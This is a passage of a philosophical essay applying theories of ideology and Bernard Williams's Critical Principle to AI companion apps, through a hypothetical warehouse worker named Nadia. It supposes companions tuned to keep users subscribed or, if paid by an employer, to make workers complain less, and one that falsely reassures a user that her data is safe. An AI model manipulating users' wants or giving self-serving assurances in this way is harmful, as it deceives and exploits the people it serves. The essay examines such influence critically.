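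Another way to avoid a list of true needs is to let users judge for themselves once they have the facts. *Theories of Ideology* summarises the philosopher Raymond Geuss's three ways to criticise an ideology. Critics can argue that people formed their beliefs by a faulty process, that the beliefs have bad effects, or that people would have reason to reject the beliefs if they understood where the beliefs came from. A critic taking the third approach could ask whether Nadia would still want the app if she learned how she came to want it.

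Suppose an engineer tells Nadia that the company tried forty personalities on its customers and kept the one whose users renewed most often, and that her companion asks about her sister because users who talk about their families rarely cancel. Nadia might laugh, say that every café chooses its music to please customers, and talk to the companion that night as usual. Her want would then pass the test, whatever a critic thought of it. Or she might feel that the company had manipulated her, and lose interest. If she felt used but still opened the app at eleven, she would have her own reason to see the want as something the company had done to her.

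Two experiments have come close to running this test on beliefs. In one, people turned against a conspiracy theory once they learned that a model had argued for it with false claims. In the other, labels that exposed a chatbot's manipulative phrases greatly weakened its effect. To test wants, researchers could tell half of an app's long-standing users how the company had tuned it and see how many of them leave.

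In *Ideal Speech* (London Review of Books), Geoffrey Hawthorn calls criticism based on origins opaque, and it is not obvious why a bad origin should count against a desire. A man may have taken up swimming to impress someone he now dislikes, and still love it. Geuss's question allows for this, because the man can know exactly how his desire arose and still want to swim.

It is harder to say what Nadia should base her answer on. Bernard Williams proposes a very similar test for beliefs in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He recognises that almost any belief will survive if people judge its history by everything else they currently believe, and that the test adds nothing if a critic judges it by outside standards. He therefore imagines people starting with their present beliefs and working through a series of questions. For Nadia, this might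 mean hearing the engineer's account, going a month without the app, and discussing it with her colleagues rather than her companion.

Williams is mainly interested in how people come to accept that others have power over them. Suppose a group believes a story that justifies another group's greater power. Under what Williams calls the Critical Principle, if they believe it basically because of the stronger group's power, their acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate. He doesn't think power discredits every belief it produces. Children learn geography under compulsion, and he describes much successful education as "a benign form of seduction". But teachers have no obvious reason to teach false geography, and pupils learn other ways to find out whether what they were taught is true.

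Suppose Nadia asks her companion whether she should worry that the company stores everything she says. It tells her that the company takes good care of its users, and she believes it. If she asked Williams's questions, she would notice that she believes this only because the companion said so, and that a dishonest company would have trained it to give the same answer. She would have no good reason to rely on the assurance. If the companion had taught her French verbs, she could have trusted it more, because the company gains nothing by teaching her the wrong ones and she can look them up.

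The principle also weakens a company's defence that its users are happy, but only if the company produced their happiness in the wrong way, since a good restaurant also produces its customers' satisfaction. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams calls the principle sound and says the difficulty is deciding what counts as "produced by" power.

Later philosophers have interpreted the test differently. Glen Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, takes Williams to be asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Nadia's feelings about the app would pass easily, because nobody is forcing her to use it. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2022) interprets the test as asking what people could accept on reflection. This second reading is more useful for chatbots, which influence people without force.

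Either version explains little about the warehouse. The app company made Nadia content, but her employer sets the hours that make her lonely and had no part in designing the companion. To connect the two, a critic has to explain why an app built to sell subscriptions would produce the desires that a warehouse employer needs its workers to have.

### Why would a society get the wants it needs?

A warehouse runs more smoothly if its workers are content, but that doesn't explain why they are content. Rosen's book *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996) attacks theories of ideology for leaving out this kind of explanation. The psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich had asked why most hungry people don't steal and most exploited people don't go on strike. According to the theory of ideology, it is because they have false ideas about their situation, which they have because those ideas keep society going. Rosen accepts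 that people can have such false ideas, but he sees no good evidence for this account of why they have them.

Rosen uses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen to show why biologists can explain things by their effects, as they often do. Giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves. A species can't plan, but natural selection explains how this happened, since giraffes with longer necks left more offspring. Rosen argues that Marxists have no comparable account of how societies get the beliefs they need. Instead, they can fall back on reasoning that because people accept an oppressive society, it must have given them false beliefs. Reviewing the book, Herzog (1997) sums up Rosen's opinion of the theory as "a spectacular mess".

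One reply is that the people who benefit from a society also own its newspapers and studios, so their ideas spread. Rosen answers that this explains why the owners believe what suits them, but not why everyone else agrees. If interests shape ideas, workers should form ideas that suit them. Similarly, a company can train a chatbot to praise long shifts, but packers still have to believe it, and Mercier would expect them to be sceptical.

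Rosen also suggests that people may obey because they cannot coordinate resistance. A lone gunman can hold a roomful of hostages, even though they know that together they could overpower him, because none of them can organise the rush. They obey without believing that he has any right to command them. Nadia and her colleagues might be in the same position. If all of them refused late shifts, the warehouse would have to change the rota, but anyone who refused alone could lose her job.

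Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, also challenges the idea that false consciousness explains why people submit. Suther (2024), in *Marxism as Idealism*, replies that people are responsible for their way of life and open to reasons to change it, and that Roberts's hopes for emancipation arguably depend on this. Suther may be right, but people can be open to every good reason and still be stuck, as the hostages are.

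A secret ballot at the warehouse would help distinguish between these explanations. If most packers voted for shorter shifts that none of them had dared to ask for, their wants would be intact, and their problem would be coordinating. If most voted to keep the rota, the critical theorist would have a stronger case, although the packers might simply like the hours.

### Can training for engagement supply the mechanism?

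Training a chatbot for engagement resembles natural selection. A company tries different versions and keeps the ones that bring users back, so features can spread because of their effects on people even if nobody planned them. Meta's assistant became more bubbly this way when the company trained it to earn heart emojis. Selection is the kind of explanation Rosen asked for, but it explains only why people want to talk to the chatbot.

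Training a companion to bring users back does not necessarily make them obedient. A companion that made Nadia furious about her rota every night might hold her attention better than one that soothed her. In the farewell experiment, anger accounted for some of the extra messages people sent. If angry users came back more often, training would favour a companion that caused unrest at the warehouse. Engagement training would serve the social order only if contented users came back more, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

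Selection could favour obedience if someone paid for it. Suppose Nadia's employer bought the app for all its packers and renewed the contract only when fewer of them complained or quit. The developer would keep whichever version of the companion had that effect, perhaps without knowing why it worked. This would supply the mechanism Rosen needs, and Williams's principle would also apply, because the employer's power would have helped to produce the workers' acceptance of its rules. Investors and app stores might have a weaker effect of the same kind if they avoided apps that encouraged strikes, but that would need evidence.

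A defender could also drop the claim that the wants exist because they keep people obedient. The app might pacify Nadia by accident, as a good pub near the warehouse might. That would still support the third premise, which concerns only what the wants do, but the resulting theory is weaker than the traditional one. Matteo Bianchin, who defends a theory of ideology, accepts that such a theory must explain how ideological beliefs arise, as well as what they do and what is wrong with them.

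The app could also keep workers obedient without changing what they want from their jobs. If forty packers each spend the evening with an AI companion, they have fewer chances to find out that the others hate the rota too. They would then find it harder to act together, as the hostages do. Rosen thinks that ideology, if it exists at all, is more likely to consist of oppressed people being unaware of the interests they share than of a doctrine they all believe.

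### When is a pacifying influence domination?

A nurse with a bad back takes painkillers so that she can keep doing a job that is damaging her spine. Without them, she might quit or demand a machine for lifting patients, so the hospital benefits. Although the pills keep her willing to do work that harms her, hardly anyone would say that their maker dominates her. An influence can therefore help people put up with harm without being domination.

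The nurse knows what the pills do and why she takes them, whereas Nadia may not know why she keeps opening the app. Williams describes the most basic kind of freedom as not being in another's power, particularly their "unrecognized power". This suggests a narrower fourth premise. Influence over people's wants is domination when someone uses it to keep an advantage over them and the people influenced would reject those wants if they understood what was going on.

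The narrower premise would cover an employer who secretly paid for a soothing companion, provided the packers would object if they knew. It would not cover an app that pacified people by accident, unless social structures can dominate people too. The premise also brings the Frankfurt School's idea of domination closer to the republican one, because it requires someone whose power the victims could challenge.

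### A critique that undermines itself

Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985) that Horkheimer and Adorno's critique of reason was so sweeping that it undermined itself. If reason has become an instrument of domination, we have no grounds to trust their own reasoning either. Anyone who says that AI and the culture around it have shaped everybody's wants faces the same problem, because the critic's wish for a freer society would be one of those wants.

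Horkheimer and Adorno acknowledge this difficulty in the preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, where they say that a free society depends on enlightened thought and admit that they are assuming this. Karen Ng (2015), in *Ideology Critique from Hegel and Marx to Critical Theory*, follows Geuss in treating self-reference as part of what makes a theory critical. Critics of an ideology belong to the society they criticise, just as philosophers who study the limits of reason must use reason.

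Critics who belong to a society influenced by AI can still consistently say that AI has distorted many people's wants, perhaps including some of their own. They only need enough sound judgement to recognise the distortion. If AI had ruined everyone's judgement, no one would have grounds for saying so, because the critics' own judgement would be ruined too.

Habermas proposed to judge beliefs by what people would agree on in a discussion free from improper power. Williams doubts that anyone can define improper power before the discussion starts. For example, a chatbot that knew more than everyone else and could answer any objection in a second might be the most useful participant, or it might have far too much power over the result.

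### What would count against it?

A determined critic can explain anything Nadia does as a sign of domination. If she never complains, the critic can say the app has pacified her. If she complains and nothing changes, the critic can say society permits only harmless protest. If she cancels her subscription, the critic can say she will soon buy another distraction. MacIntyre held that rational people say what evidence would count against their beliefs, and he thought Marcuse had cut himself off from such criticism by arguing against tolerance. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes Geuss, who also says that for a critical theory to give us knowledge, we need to know what would confirm it and what would show it to be false.

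The Frankfurt School did sometimes test its ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adorno worked with psychologists at Berkeley on *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), which used a questionnaire to measure traits that might make people receptive to fascism. Later researchers found a serious flaw in the questionnaire. Agreeing with a statement always counted as authoritarian, so people who tend to agree with everything scored too high. But they could find this flaw only because Adorno and the psychologists had committed to a definite measure.

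Critics of AI could likewise agree in advance to drop the charge of domination if users who knew how a company had tuned their AI companions still wanted them, and if workers with free access to a companion were as willing as others to ask for better hours. If both turned out to be true and the critics replied that the domination must lie deeper, MacIntyre's objection would apply to them too.

### Repeating the industry's boasts

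Some critics may be basing their view of AI's power on the claims of the companies that sell it. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's exaggerated claims and then warns about the consequences. The writer Cory Doctorow had similarly argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that critics are too ready to believe advertising companies, which tell their clients that they can control what people buy. He thinks the big technology companies owe their power mainly to monopoly, which leaves people with few alternatives whether or not anyone has changed their minds.

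This complaint is weaker where academic and government researchers have measured AI's influence themselves, as they have with persuasion. Companies also have a reason to play down their influence when they talk to regulators. But the measured effects are limited and often fade, so the claim that AI controls what everyone wants fits the companies' marketing better than it fits the evidence.

Exaggerating AI's power could also make people more obedient. If Nadia thought companion apps had pacified all her colleagues at the warehouse, she would see little point in asking them whether they wanted shorter shifts.
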